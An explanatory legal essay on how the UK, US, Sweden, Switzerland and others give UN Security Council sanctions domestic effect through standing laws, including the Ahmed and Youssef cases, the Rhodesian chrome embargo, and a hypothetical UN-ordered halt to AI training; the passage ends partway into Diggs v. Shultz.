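# National laws that put UN Security Council sanctions into effect without a new parliamentary vote

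## Why a binding UN decision still needs domestic law

The United Nations Security Council is a body of fifteen states with primary responsibility, under the UN Charter, for international peace and security. Its sanctions are measures short of armed force. The Council can order governments to freeze the money of named people, stop arms sales to a country or turn away an airline's aircraft. These orders go to states, but the people who have to act on them are mostly private, such as bank compliance officers or exporters of machine tools, and they answer to the law of the country they work in. Each state must therefore take its own legal step to make the sanctions binding on them.

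A bill usually takes weeks or months to pass, but a customer can empty an account in minutes. Instead of passing a new act after every Security Council vote, many states have enacted a standing law, a statute already in force that gives effect to later Council decisions or lets the executive do so. How well these laws work also matters outside sanctions. A binding international order to halt AI training would face the same problem, because it would bind governments, while the companies doing the training are subject to national law.

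### What the Charter obliges states to do

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council must determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists before it can impose sanctions. It may then recommend a response or decide on one. Article 41 covers measures without armed force, which "may include" interrupting economic relations, transport and communications, and severing diplomatic ties. The 1945 text did not mention asset freezes on individuals, but its open wording left room for the Council to order them later.

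Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council", which makes those decisions binding. Recommendations create no such duty. The Council rarely cites Article 25 when it relies on it. The UN's Repertory of Practice counts only four resolutions between 1985 and 1999 that expressly invoked the article. Lawyers look instead for the phrase "Acting under Chapter VII" and the verb "decides", and they usually treat "urges" or "calls upon" as less than an order.

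Under Article 48, in Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council may require action from all members or only some. Members must carry out its decisions "directly and through their action in the appropriate international agencies". This allows them to act through a common body, as EU states do. The word "directly" describes how states must perform their duty, but it does not turn a resolution into a rule that a court can apply to a bank.

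Under Article 103, a member's duties under the Charter prevail over conflicting duties under any other international agreement. A government therefore cannot cite a trade treaty or an aviation agreement as a reason to ignore sanctions. Kolb (2004), in *Does Article 103 of the Charter of the United Nations Apply*, finds the article full of uncertainties but also describes its main aim as priority over other treaty commitments. The article does not rank a resolution above a national constitution or statute. Article 2(7) exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII from the Charter's ban on intervention in domestic affairs, so the Council may demand changes inside a country, but the state still has to make them.

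### From a resolution to a name on a list

The asset freeze that banks now apply to Al-Qaida began as a measure against the Taliban. In resolution 1267, adopted on 15 October 1999, the UN Security Council demanded that the Taliban hand over Usama bin Laden and determined that their failure to meet its earlier demands threatened international peace. It required all states, from 14 November, to freeze Taliban funds and deny Taliban aircraft permission to take off or land. The resolution did not list specific accounts or aircraft. The Council left that to a sanctions committee, a body of all fifteen Council members that manages one sanctions regime, and states had to freeze whatever the committee designated.

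The Council still makes the rule by resolution, and a committee still decides whose name falls under it. Naming a person, company or ship in this way is called a listing. On 11 March 2025 the successor committee, which now covers ISIL as well as Al-Qaida, amended twelve entries on its list. The asset freeze, travel ban and arms embargo on those people came from paragraph 1 of resolution 2734 (2024), according to Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends Twelve Entries* (2025).

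A Security Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members. Sanctions committees work by consensus, which gives all fifteen members a veto, according to Security Council Report's *Sanctions Committees* (2006). Under the UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023), the Al-Qaida committee circulates proposed listings in writing and treats silence for ten working days as consent. A member that wants more time can place a hold, which expires after six months, or nine in extraordinary circumstances, unless a resolution sets another deadline. The proposal is then approved if no member has objected. If members cannot agree, a state may take the matter to the Council.

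Once the committee agrees on a name, the UN secretariat publishes the updated list by the end of the next working day and notifies every member state. The guidelines then "encourage" governments to pass it on to banks, customs agents and border posts. The lists change often, so a state that needed a parliamentary vote for each update would rarely be up to date. For example, Bahamas Customs' *Click2Clear* news page carries notices of a ship added to the Libya list on 22 July 2026 and of four amended Al-Qaida and ISIL entries on 13 August.

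Some binding sanctions come with no UN list. In *Resolution 1373 (2001)*, adopted seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September, the UN Security Council ordered every state to freeze "without delay" the funds of people who commit or facilitate terrorist acts, and to make financing terrorism a crime. Each state must identify the targets itself, whereas the UN names them under its Al-Qaida regime. A Council committee only monitors what states report. A national law that only refers to a UN list therefore cannot fulfil the duty to freeze these funds. The necessary legislation can also be missing for years. In 2006, more than four years after the resolution was adopted, Sweden reported that European Community law still lacked the legal basis to freeze the assets of terrorists with their roots and main activities inside the EU. This appears in Sweden's entry in CAHDI's *The implementation of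 United Nations sanctions* (2006), a database kept by the Council of Europe's committee of legal advisers.

### What only national law can supply

A bank that refuses to let a customer withdraw money appears to be breaking a contract, so it needs a law that overrides the contract, and it will want protection if the customer sues. The Small Arms Survey's *Arms Embargo Self-Assessment Tool*, a questionnaire for governments, includes a question on whether a state has a legal basis for shielding private firms from claims over complying with sanctions. Someone also has to license exceptions so that a listed person can buy food or pay a lawyer.

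The UN Security Council leaves punishment to states. In resolution 1267 it only "calls upon" them to prosecute violators and impose "appropriate penalties", without setting a sentence or naming a prosecutor. Even in resolution 1373, where the Council orders states to create crimes, states have to write those crimes into their own law. The penalties differ widely. Under South Africa's arms control statute, which the Small Arms Survey gives as an example, courts can impose a fine, a prison term of 10 to 25 years, or both. Sweden's *Lag om internationella sanktioner* (2025), published in Svensk författningssamling, the official law gazette, sets a maximum of six years in prison for a serious sanctions offence, even one involving military equipment.

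Many states' constitutions make treaties such as the UN Charter part of national law, but even there a Security Council decision may need a further domestic act before it binds banks. Owada (2014), in *Problems of Interaction Between the International and Domestic Legal Orders*, includes Greece, the Netherlands, Namibia and Japan among these states. Before courts apply a treaty provision, they ask whether a judge can enforce it as it stands or whether it first needs a legislative or executive act. An instruction that "all States shall" freeze certain funds, with no penalties specified, seems to need such an act. Owada cites *Diggs v. Richardson* (1976), in which a US federal appeals court declined to enforce a Council resolution on Namibia at the request of private plaintiffs because the resolution called on governments to act and gave individuals no rights that a court could protect.

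These states' practice is better evidence than the theory. The Netherlands relies on a Sanctions Act of 1977. Namibia passed a statute in 2014 with a part on Security Council resolutions that covers the publication of lists, freezing orders and offences. Switzerland comes closest to automatic effect but still needs national law to achieve it. One Swiss government ordinance provides for the automatic adoption of UN lists (Article 6a), but the penalties for breaking its rules come from the country's own Embargo Act (Article 6).

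A single UN member can have several legal systems. The Netherlands, Aruba, Curaçao and Sint Maarten each implement UN sanctions separately, according to the *Report of the Netherlands on the implementation of Security Council resolutions* (Permanent Mission of the Netherlands to the United Nations, 2017). The Kingdom of the Netherlands as a whole remains accountable under international law if one of the four falls behind.

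### Five ways to put one listing into effect

Standing laws differ mainly in how much someone still has to do after the UN acts. Suppose that on a Monday the Al-Qaida committee lists a fictional shipping agent, Corvane Trading, which has accounts in several countries.

Corvane's bank in Zurich is bound at once because Swiss law uses direct reference, meaning that the prohibition applies to whoever is on the UN list at the time. No Swiss official has to sign anything first. In a real case, the committee changed the same list on 26 March 2026, and the Swiss government's *Sanctions* (2026) announced a day later that the government had updated its public database. VQF (2026), a body that supervises Swiss financial intermediaries, told them that the change was directly applicable. The database entry informed banks of the listing but did not make it binding.

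Other states require an implementing regulation, a legal instrument that the executive makes under a statute. Australia's *Charter of the United Nations Act 1945* lets the Governor-General make regulations to carry out binding Chapter VII decisions that do not involve armed force. Parliament need not vote again, but no assets are frozen until a regulation is made. If ministers had to make a new regulation for each name, Corvane could lawfully move its money until they did so. They can avoid this delay with a regulation that refers to the UN list, so that later listings take effect as they do in Zurich.

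In the European Union, the legal instrument is an EU regulation rather than a national law. The EU Council, made up of ministers from the member states, first adopts a decision under the common foreign and security policy, then adopts or amends a regulation. The regulation applies directly in every member state, as Sweden describes in its latest entry in CAHDI's *The implementation of United Nations sanctions* (2026). No national parliament has to act. But in a member state with no interim measure of its own, Corvane's bank has no duty to freeze the assets until the EU amends its regulation.

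Sweden has such an interim freeze. Since January 2024 its financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, has issued a temporary freezing decision when the UN lists somebody. The decision binds everyone in Sweden, including people and firms that the regulator does not supervise, and it lasts until the EU implements the listing. Corvane could challenge the decision in an administrative court. The regulator must act "as soon as possible", which shortens the gap, but a few hours or days could still pass between the UN listing and the Swedish decision.

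The last route is a decree that parliament approves afterwards. If the EU had taken no action on the Al-Qaida regime, the Swedish government could decree that the UN sanctions apply and set out the prohibitions itself. Under the act in Svensk författningssamling, it would have one month to submit the decree to the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, which would have two months (not counting long recesses) to consider it. If the government missed its deadline, or if the Riksdag refused or failed to decide in time, the decree would lapse and Corvane's money would no longer be frozen. This is a reserve power that has been little used. In its 2006 entry for CAHDI, Sweden reported that since joining the EU in 1995 it had not put any UN sanctions into effect by the equivalent route in an earlier act.

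The classification sorts legal techniques, and a country may use one for an asset freeze and another for an export ban. Sweden, for example, has three of the five routes.

### List changes and new measures

Corvane is an easy case because the prohibition already exists. Adding, removing or correcting a name under an existing regime is a list change, and the legal work it depends on was finished long ago. A new measure is a prohibition the Council has not imposed before, such as a ban on a further class of goods, and it requires much more legal work. Someone has to define the goods, decide who may license exceptions, settle what happens to contracts that firms have already signed, and set a penalty.

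The quickest standing laws speed up only list changes. When Switzerland introduced its automatic system in March 2016, the law firm Baker McKenzie told clients that it covered only the UN's lists and that the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, would still decide on substantive provisions and changes to them. Under section 20 of Sweden's act, the regulator Finansinspektionen may likewise order an interim freeze only where the EU will carry out the UN decision by amending a regulation it has already adopted, so it cannot order one for a wholly new sanctions regime.

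A domestic law written to carry out one sanctions measure may not cover the next. In 2003, resolution 1483 required states not only to freeze Iraqi assets but also to transfer the frozen funds to a Development Fund for Iraq. Three years later, Sweden still called this "legally complicated" because a transfer without the owner's consent could amount to confiscation. It planned to refer the question to an official commission, according to CAHDI. Resolution 1267 was also a new measure when the Council adopted it in 1999, and its asset freeze took effect after thirty days. The delay was an ultimatum to the Taliban, but it also gave governments time to prepare.

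How fast a state enforces new listings is therefore weak evidence of how fast it could enforce an unfamiliar kind of measure. Snapback, the procedure that restored earlier UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025, is a harder test because it brought back whole sets of prohibitions as well as names. An AI halt would be harder still, because it would be a new measure in every country. If the Security Council had voted that Monday to ban leasing ships to an entire country, instead of listing one shipping agent, nobody in Zurich would have been bound until the Federal Council acted, and Finansinspektionen would have had no power to act.

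## The United Kingdom: from executive orders to automatic designation

Britain has implemented UN sanctions under two standing laws. The United Nations Act 1946 gave ministers one broad power and left the rest to their judgment. The Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 sets out what ministers may do in far more detail, and it gives UN listings effect without a new ministerial decision. Britain had to change the law because it was leaving the European Union, but much of the newer drafting is probably a response to a case the government lost in 2010.

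### The 1946 Act

Section 1 of the United Nations Act 1946 applied when the Security Council called on the British government to apply measures under Article 41 of the Charter. It allowed the King to "make such provision as appears to Him necessary or expedient" for applying those measures effectively. He did so by Order in Council, which ministers write and the monarch formally approves. The power expressly covered the "apprehension, trial and punishment" of offenders, so an order that froze an account could also make it a crime to pay money out of it. The wording and its history appear in the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Her Majesty's Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others* (2010), usually called *Ahmed*.

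Parliament had no vote on these orders. Ministers laid them before both Houses for information after making them, and neither House had a procedure for debating or rejecting them. A joint committee could check the drafting but not the policy. The Act also exempted the orders from a rule then in force that required the government to publish such instruments 40 days before making them.

Parliament chose this arrangement knowingly. In the 1946 debates Viscount Swinton, for the opposition, told the Lords that UN action had to be prompt and immediate if the organisation was to succeed. In the Commons, W. S. Morrison praised the procedure for its "combination of speed and authority". Speakers had sanctions against aggressor states in mind, and nobody suggested that the Council might one day require Britain to freeze the bank accounts of people living in London.

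The power worked as quickly as its supporters had hoped. The Council adopted resolution 1373, its general order against terrorist financing, on 28 September 2001. Ministers made an Order in Council on 9 October, and it took effect the next day. It became an offence to make funds available, without a Treasury licence, to a person involved in terrorism. Parliament also passed a statute that overlapped with the order. It received the bill on 12 November and finished on 14 December, eleven weeks after the resolution. Freezing orders under that statute need the approval of both Houses and expire after two years, whereas the Order in Council had no time limit.

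Some MPs had already objected to the 1946 procedure. In 1999 the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee examined an order on Sierra Leone that arguably went further than the resolution it implemented. The committee asked for a vote in both Houses on all such orders. The government refused because Britain would breach its duties under the Charter if Parliament rejected an order.

### Why two orders failed in *Ahmed*

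By 2006 the Treasury was freezing assets under two Orders in Council. The Terrorism Order implemented resolution 1373, which requires each state to identify its own targets. The Al-Qaida and Taliban Order implemented the regime that began with resolution 1267, under which a sanctions committee names the targets. Five men challenged the orders, and the Supreme Court found each order unlawful in whole or in part, for different reasons.

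Under the Terrorism Order, the Treasury could designate anyone it had reasonable grounds to suspect was, or might be, involved in terrorism. In August 2007 it sent almost identical letters to three brothers from East London. The police had never arrested or charged any of them with a terrorism offence. From then on, any payment to them was a crime unless the Treasury had licensed it. Lord Justice Sedley, an appeal judge, described people in this position as effectively prisoners of the state. The wife of Hany Youssef, another of the five, had to report all household spending to the Treasury, including what her children spent.

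The court struck down the whole Terrorism Order because the Treasury had added its own test of suspicion. Resolution 1373 requires states to freeze the assets of people "who commit, or attempt to commit, terrorist acts", and it does not mention suspects. Lord Phillips, the court's president, took this to mean the assets of criminals. He thought a state could comply by freezing a defendant's assets before trial and keeping them frozen after a conviction. Lord Hope, who gave the leading judgment, accepted that a test of suspicion might be expedient because it made targets easier to identify. But he held that the word "expedient" could not justify interfering with basic rights more than the resolution made unavoidable.

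The Al-Qaida Order had the opposite problem, because it followed the UN text faithfully. Article 3(1)(b) applied the freeze to "any person designated by the Sanctions Committee". This direct reference left the British government with no decision of its own that a judge could usefully review. The Treasury argued that a listed man could still dispute in court whether his name was on the list. Lord Phillips called the argument "unreal", since the man objected to the reasons for his listing, which no court anywhere could examine.

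By June 2009 the British government thought that Youssef's listing was no longer appropriate and had asked the committee to remove him. Other members would not agree, so his assets stayed frozen in Britain.

The court was unanimous on the Terrorism Order and divided six to one on article 3(1)(b), according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2010). Lord Brown dissented, stressing that the Al-Qaida Order did what the resolutions required and that Britain had to honour its Charter obligations in full.

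### What broad words can authorise

Both rulings rest on what English lawyers call the principle of legality. Lord Hoffmann had stated it in an earlier case, *Simms*: "Fundamental rights cannot be overridden by general or ambiguous words." Parliament can override such rights, but it has to do so expressly or in words that allow no other reading. Otherwise there is too great a risk that members voted for a general phrase without noticing what it would permit. Section 1 of the 1946 Act did not mention either of the rights at stake in *Ahmed*, which were the peaceful enjoyment of property and access to a court.

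The decision left ministers with considerable power. The claimants had argued that the Act let the executive copy specific UN measures into British law but not design a legal regime around them. Lord Phillips rejected this, noting that section 1 provides for offences and punishments. He also declined to limit the Act to the kinds of sanctions Parliament had in mind in 1946. Lord Hope accepted that some interference with property was foreseeable in any sanctions law, but concluded that a freeze so severe, with no end date and no effective means of challenge, needed express authority from Parliament.

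Lord Phillips added a limit that depends on how the Security Council words its decisions. One paragraph of resolution 1373 requires states to prevent terrorists from using their territory for attacks on other countries. Counsel for the Treasury reluctantly accepted that, on his reading of the Act, this would have let ministers introduce indefinite detention of foreign nationals by Order in Council. Lord Phillips replied that preventing such use of territory is an objective, whereas the Act refers to "measures", which must be specific enough to apply. On this reasoning, a vague UN instruction gives ministers less power than a precise one. A Council decision telling states to "prevent dangerous AI development" would be open to the same objection, but a ban on training runs above a stated size would look more like a measure.

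Lord Rodger suggested a middle course, in which the 1946 Act would support even a far-reaching order if it was short-lived and Parliament replaced it with a statute as soon as practically possible. The government could then have acted quickly by executive order in the first weeks, and Parliament would have made the lasting decision.

### The refusal to suspend the ruling

The court gave its judgment on 27 January 2010. The Treasury wanted time to put a lawful freeze in place, so it asked the court to delay the judgment's effect by eight weeks for the Terrorism Order and six weeks for the relevant part of the Al-Qaida Order. The sums at risk were secret. The terrorism orders of 2001, 2006 and 2009 covered 25, 13 and 21 designations respectively, and the UN list included 18 people and four organisations in Britain.

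In a second judgment in *Her Majesty's Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others* (2010), given on 4 February, six of the seven UK Supreme Court justices refused to suspend the court's ruling against the asset-freezing orders. Lord Phillips explained that the orders had been void from the day ministers made them, so a suspension could not make them valid for a few more weeks. It would only lead banks to believe that they still had to hold the money. He would not allow a procedure "designed to obfuscate the effect of its judgment". Lord Hope dissented. He accepted that a suspension would have no legal effect on the freezes, but he thought banks would in practice keep the accounts frozen until the court's order took effect, which he considered worthwhile.

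Parliament then passed the Terrorist Asset-Freezing (Temporary Provisions) Act 2010, which received royal assent on 10 February, six days after the refusal. It treated the terrorism orders as validly made and ran until the end of the year, by which time a permanent statute had replaced it. The Al-Qaida listings needed less fixing because an EU regulation that applied directly in Britain already froze the same people's assets. The Treasury mainly had to supply enforcement measures.

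This episode weakens the usual argument for bypassing Parliament, which is that a vote takes too long. With a bill ready and an obvious emergency, Parliament took less time in 2010 than ministers had taken to make their order in 2001. But the 2010 Act revived rules that banks already knew, so members did not have to settle what to prohibit or who would enforce it, as they would have to for a new measure.

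### How the 2018 Act is built

While Britain belonged to the EU, it adopted UN sanctions mainly through EU law. The 2018 Act replaced that arrangement, as the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Post-Legislative Scrutiny Memorandum* (2024) explains. At 11 pm on 31 December 2020, when EU law stopped applying, 1,084 EU designations carried over into regulations that ministers had already prepared.

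Section 1 lets a minister make sanctions regulations to comply with a "UN obligation", which the Act defines as an obligation that Britain has by virtue of a Security Council resolution. A minister can also make them to comply with any other obligation under an international agreement, or to serve one of a list of British policy purposes, such as national security or respect for human rights. The regulations must state which purpose they serve. At the end of 2023, regimes based only on UN or other international obligations covered 899 people, organisations and ships, and Britain's autonomous sanctions covered 3,383 people and organisations.

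The Act separates UN obligations from other treaty duties because it gives ministers wider powers to meet them. Sections 3 to 7 set out the ordinary types of sanction, which cover finance, company directorships, immigration, trade, aircraft and shipping. A minister acting under another treaty can use only those types. For a UN obligation, section 8 also allows any other prohibition or requirement that the minister "considers that it is appropriate to impose" for the purposes of compliance. Section 8 is meant to cover any Council demands that nobody foresaw in 2018.

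Section 8 is the closest equivalent in the 2018 Act to the 1946 power, and it may have the same weakness. The FCDO describes it as covering sanctions "required" for compliance with UN obligations, but the statute sets a looser test, which is what the minister considers appropriate. In *Ahmed*, the court struck down the Terrorism Order because it went beyond what the resolution required to what the Treasury found useful. A court that applied the same principle to section 8 could well read "appropriate" narrowly where a regulation severely restricted basic rights. A domestic ban on AI training does not fit easily under the ordinary headings, so a British minister carrying out an AI halt would probably have to rely on section 8. If the halt came from a treaty body instead of the Security Council, the minister could not use section 8.

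The *Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018* is much more explicit about listings. Section 13 covers regulations meant to carry out a UN duty against people whom the Council or one of its committees has named. These regulations "must provide for those persons to be designated persons". The section expressly permits them to do this by direct reference to a UN document "as varied or supplemented from time to time". Section 7 contains a similar permission for ships that the UN has designated.

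The duty in section 13 covers only the content of regulations that a minister has decided to make. Under section 1, a minister "may" make regulations but is not required to, even though Britain would breach the Charter if it ignored a new UN regime. List changes are automatic under the Act, but a new measure still depends on a minister choosing to make regulations, as happened with the restored Iran sanctions in 2025.

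Parliament also adopted the test of suspicion that had led the Supreme Court to quash the Terrorism Order. Under section 11, a minister who designates someone by name for autonomous sanctions needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" that the person is involved in an activity that the regulations specify, and must normally give a statement of reasons. In 2022 Parliament added an urgent procedure, which lets ministers copy a designation by the United States, the EU, Australia or Canada for 56 days and extend it once for another 56 days. None of these conditions applies to names that come from the UN through section 13, for which the committee's decision is enough.

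### Parliament's part after 2018

Regulations under the 2018 Act follow one of two main procedures. When a minister acts only to meet a UN obligation, the regulations can take effect without a vote and stay in force unless either House annuls them. Regulations that serve British policy purposes may also take effect at once, but they lapse after 28 days, not counting long recesses, unless both Houses approve them.

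The second procedure can be very fast. Ministers laid *The Global Anti-Corruption Sanctions Regulations 2021*, a set of autonomous sanctions, before Parliament at 11 am on 26 April 2021. They came into force at noon, and both Houses approved them afterwards. Parliament asks for less control over UN measures because, as ministers said in 1999, voting one down would put Britain in breach of its international obligations. Even so, each House can now stop regulations, which it could not do under the 1946 Act.

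### One listing under regulation 5

*The ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida (United Nations Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* show how section 13 works. Under regulation 5, each "person for the time being named on" the UN's ISIL and Al-Qaida list "is a designated person" for the purposes of the asset freeze and the ban on military supplies. Ministers use the same formula in other regulations, such as the North Korea regulations reproduced in Better Regulation's *Designation of persons named by or under UN Security Council Resolutions* (2019).

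Suppose Corvane Trading, the fictional shipping agent from the previous section, also has an account in London. When the committee lists Corvane on the Monday, Corvane immediately becomes a designated person in Britain without a minister signing anything, because it is now a person "for the time being named". Regulation 8 then prohibits anyone from dealing with its funds, which includes moving them, letting Corvane use them or changing their amount or location. Regulation 9 prohibits paying money to it, and regulation 15 prohibits exporting military goods to it.

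The freeze extends to companies in which Corvane holds more than half of the shares or votes, and to any company it could be expected to control in practice. It also applies to British people and firms abroad, so a British accountant who moved Corvane's money from an office in Singapore would break it.

Criminal liability can begin after the designation, because a person commits the offence only if they know, or have reasonable cause to suspect, that the funds belong to a designated person. A clerk who released Corvane's money ten minutes after a decision in New York, before news of it reached London, would probably have committed no crime. The Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) shortens this delay by publishing a notice and updating its own list of targets. As in Switzerland, banks learn of the freeze from the notice, but the notice does not create it.

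A bank that paid out after the notice would risk prosecution. The main financial offences carry a maximum of seven years in prison, according to Britain's 2022 entry in CAHDI's database. OFSI could instead impose a civil penalty of up to £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is greater. It imposed nine civil penalties, totalling about £20.8 million, between January 2021 and the end of 2023. These figures include breaches of both UN and autonomous sanctions.

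Corvane might also bank in the Cayman Islands, a British Overseas Territory with its own legal system. An Order in Council of 2020 extends the ISIL and Al-Qaida regulations to the territories, with modifications. Bermuda and Gibraltar instead use their own legislation, as do the Crown dependencies of Jersey and Guernsey. The Isle of Man can copy British regulations that date from the exit from the EU, but according to CAHDI's entry, a wholly new UN regime would need an Order in Council from London. A new measure could therefore take effect later in some British offshore financial centres than in London.

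Regulation 5 depends on the list rather than on any particular resolution, which has helped the regulations remain effective as the Council adopts new resolutions. Regulation 4 still gives their purpose as compliance with resolution 2368 of 2017, although the Council restated the asset freeze in resolution 2734 of 2024. The older reference seems not to affect new names, because the committee still keeps the same list.

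### What a court can still review

The article that the Supreme Court struck down in 2010 and the regulation that ministers made in 2019 both freeze the assets of anyone on the UN list, and neither lets a British judge end the freeze while the listing stands. The difference is that Parliament has now set the remedies itself. Under section 25 of the 2018 Act, a UN-listed person may ask the Foreign Secretary to use "best endeavours" to get their name removed at the UN. If the Foreign Secretary refuses, the person can challenge that refusal in the High Court under section 38.

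Hany Youssef, who had won in 2010, tested these sections in the High Court in *Youssef v SSFCDA* (2021). He is an Egyptian national who has lived in Britain since 1994 and has no terrorism conviction there. Egypt had proposed his listing in 2005 because a military court had convicted him in his absence, and the supporting evidence included material that was, or may have been, obtained by torture. Britain agreed to the listing on the basis of a separate assessment by its Security Service. Britain reversed its position in 2009 and tried for about five years to have him removed, without success. In 2014 the UN's Ombudsperson, who examines requests for removal, found that his statements and the material he had published amounted to support for Al-Qaida. He denies any involvement in terrorism.

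From 2010 to 2020 the freeze on Youssef's assets rested on EU law. After the *Kadi* judgment of 2008, EU courts could review the merits of such a freeze and end it even if the UN listing remained. Youssef lost that protection when Britain left the EU. He argued that the European Convention on Human Rights entitled him to similar protection in Britain, and that *Ahmed* had already rejected the remedy now available.

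Mr Justice Garnham dismissed the claim. He held that *Ahmed* depended on the general words of the 1946 Act, whereas the 2018 Act expressly covers UN obligations and provides its own procedure for going to court. He found it "implicit" in that scheme that a listed person has no other way to do so. On the Convention, he followed *Al-Dulimi v Switzerland*, a 2016 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, under which national courts must be able to make sure that a UN listing is not arbitrary. He took "arbitrary" to mean a decision made without reason or evidence, and he considered that sections 25 and 38 "comfortably" allowed for such a limited check.

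A judge reviewing a refusal under section 38 can examine everything the minister saw, using closed hearings for secret material if necessary. The judge can decide whether the minister could reasonably conclude that the person met the UN's criteria, and can find the refusal unlawful because the listing itself is arbitrary. If the person wins, the court can order the Foreign Secretary to seek their removal from the UN list, but it cannot release the money in the meantime or make the Security Council reconsider.

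John Binns, in *Balancing human rights protections and international obligations in the post-Brexit UK sanctions regime*, called the result "a watering-down of human rights protections". Binns has represented people on sanctions lists and writes from their side, but Youssef's history supports his view. The best remedy available to Youssef was an order that the government ask for his removal, which it had already been doing for five years. Garnham answered that only the Council can end a UN listing, so no other remedy would be consistent with Britain's duties under the Charter. Garnham would have refused relief anyway, because Youssef had answered the Ombudsperson's findings only with general denials.

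Youssef did not base his claim on the common law, so the judgment is stronger authority on the Convention than on the principle that decided *Ahmed*. Still, the two cases together suggest that a British statute can give a UN list automatic effect if Parliament makes its intention clear and leaves listed people some access to a court, even if that court cannot lift the freeze.

### Measures that outlast the UN decision

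If the committee later removes Corvane from the list, the freeze in Britain ends at once, because Corvane is no longer a person "for the time being named". But if the Security Council lets an entire measure expire, such as an arms embargo on a country, the British regulations that carry it out "normally remain in force and require further action to be revoked", according to CAHDI's entry.

The regulations bind people in Britain because a minister made them under an Act of Parliament. The UN obligation is the minister's reason for making them, but section 1 of the Act does not provide for them to expire when that obligation does. An exporter who resumed sales on the day the UN embargo ended could therefore still commit an offence under British law. If ministers wanted to keep the ban as an autonomous sanction, they would have to amend the regulations to say so, because section 1 requires regulations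 to state their purpose. They would need to prepare the revocation in advance to lift the ban on the same day as the UN.

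## The United States: a power the President may use or leave unused

The United States enacted its standing law a few months before Britain did. Section 5 of the United Nations Participation Act of 1945 lets the President turn a Security Council decision into orders that bind people and companies, without another vote in Congress. But the section has no automatic effect, so a bank in New York has no duty to freeze anything until the President, or an official acting for him, issues an order. Congress can take the power away for a particular product, as it did for Rhodesian chrome in 1971.

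### Section 5, phrase by phrase

The current wording is in the U.S. Code section *Economic and communication sanctions pursuant to United Nations Security Council Resolution*. The President's power arises when the Council has decided on measures under Article 41 of the Charter and has called on the United States to apply them. A recommendation would not be enough, nor would an order from a body set up under another treaty. Because the United States can veto such decisions, an American government has either supported or allowed every one that meets this test.

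Under section 5, the President "may" then act, with no deadline. Unlike Britain's 2018 Act, the section does not mention UN lists. A President who does nothing puts the country in breach of the Charter but does not break section 5. Congress kept a vote for itself only in the next section of the Act, which requires it to approve any agreement to put American forces at the Council's disposal.

Presidents have used the power at widely different speeds. Bill Clinton banned arms sales to Rwanda nine days after the Council did so in May 1994, but he took 197 days to ban imports of rough diamonds from Sierra Leone. The Council adopted its diamond resolution on 5 July 2000, and Clinton signed the order on 18 January 2001, two days before leaving office, according to *Publication of Executive Order 13194* (2001). That notice comes from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the Treasury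 that runs most US sanctions.

In the Rwanda order, Clinton also delegated his section 5 powers to the Secretaries of State and Commerce for any other arms embargo the Council might impose. A new arms embargo therefore needs action by a department but not a new presidential order.

The President may act only "to the extent necessary to apply such measures". On its face, this wording leaves less room to add to the Security Council's measures than Britain's 1946 Act, which the Terrorism Order was held to exceed in *Ahmed*.

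The section applies "notwithstanding the provisions of any other law", so an order under it can override an earlier statute that protects the trade in question. These words cannot override the Constitution or stop a later Congress from passing a contrary law.

The President may "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" economic relations and communications, including rail, sea, air, post and radio. The list closely follows Article 41. One side must be a foreign country, one of its nationals or somebody located there, and the other must be the United States or a person under its jurisdiction. A looser final phrase adds dealings "involving any property subject to the jurisdiction of the United States".

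If the Council ordered an AI halt, the President could probably use section 5 to stop an American cloud company from renting processors to a laboratory abroad. It would be much harder to use the section against an American company training a model in Texas on its own machines with American money, because no foreign party is involved. A government lawyer could argue that the section's closing phrase covers any property in the country. A court would probably want clearer wording before accepting that reading, because it would turn a sanctions law into a general power over the domestic economy.

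Anyone who wilfully breaks an order under section 5 faces a fine of up to $1 million, and individuals also face up to 20 years in prison. Until 2010 the maximums were $10,000 and ten years.

### The Rhodesian embargo and the Byrd Amendment

Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was a British colony whose white minority government declared independence in November 1965. On 16 December 1966 the Security Council banned imports of Rhodesian chrome, tobacco, asbestos and other goods, and the United States voted in favour. Twenty days later, President Lyndon Johnson put the ban into effect with Executive Order 11322, issued under section 5 of the United Nations Participation Act. The Council extended the ban to nearly all trade on 29 May 1968, and Johnson followed with Executive Order 11419 on 29 July.

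The orders did not cover everything the Council had asked for. The 1968 resolution restricted the entry of Rhodesians into UN member states, but Executive Order 11419 did not specifically include that restriction, and consular officials applied it when deciding on visas. Staats (1977), the head of Congress's audit office, reported this to the Senate in *Implementation of Economic Sanctions Against Rhodesia*. He also found that the departments in charge had not made enforcement a priority. OFAC had three investigators, who had looked into 72 suspected violations in about ten years. One firm that imported Rhodesian chess sets valued at $250,000 was fined $10,000.

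In 1971 Congress reopened part of the trade with Rhodesia. Senator Harry Byrd of Virginia secured an amendment to a military procurement bill, under which the President "may not prohibit or regulate" imports of a strategic material from a non-communist country while the United States allowed imports of the same material from communist ones. The amendment did not name Rhodesia, but it covered Rhodesian chrome, because chrome was on the list of strategic materials and the Soviet Union had supplied 60 per cent of America's metallurgical chromite in 1970. The amendment opened with its own "notwithstanding any other provision of law", and as the later statute it prevailed over section 5 of the UN Participation Act.

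OFAC issued a general licence for the Rhodesian imports on 24 January 1972. By the end of October 1976, American companies had reported buying about $150 million of Rhodesian materials, mainly chromite, ferrochrome and nickel. Staats estimated that this was roughly 5 per cent of Rhodesia's exports in the period. The US government sent the Security Council quarterly reports on the shipments, including the ships' registry, and the sanctions committee responded with press releases about a "flagrant violation".

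### *Diggs v. Shultz*

Congressman Charles Diggs sued the Treasury Secretary to stop the imports. The other plaintiffs included two Rhodesians who could not return home, a church body whose missionaries Rhodesia had deported, and an author whose book it had banned. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, decided the case on 31 October 1972.

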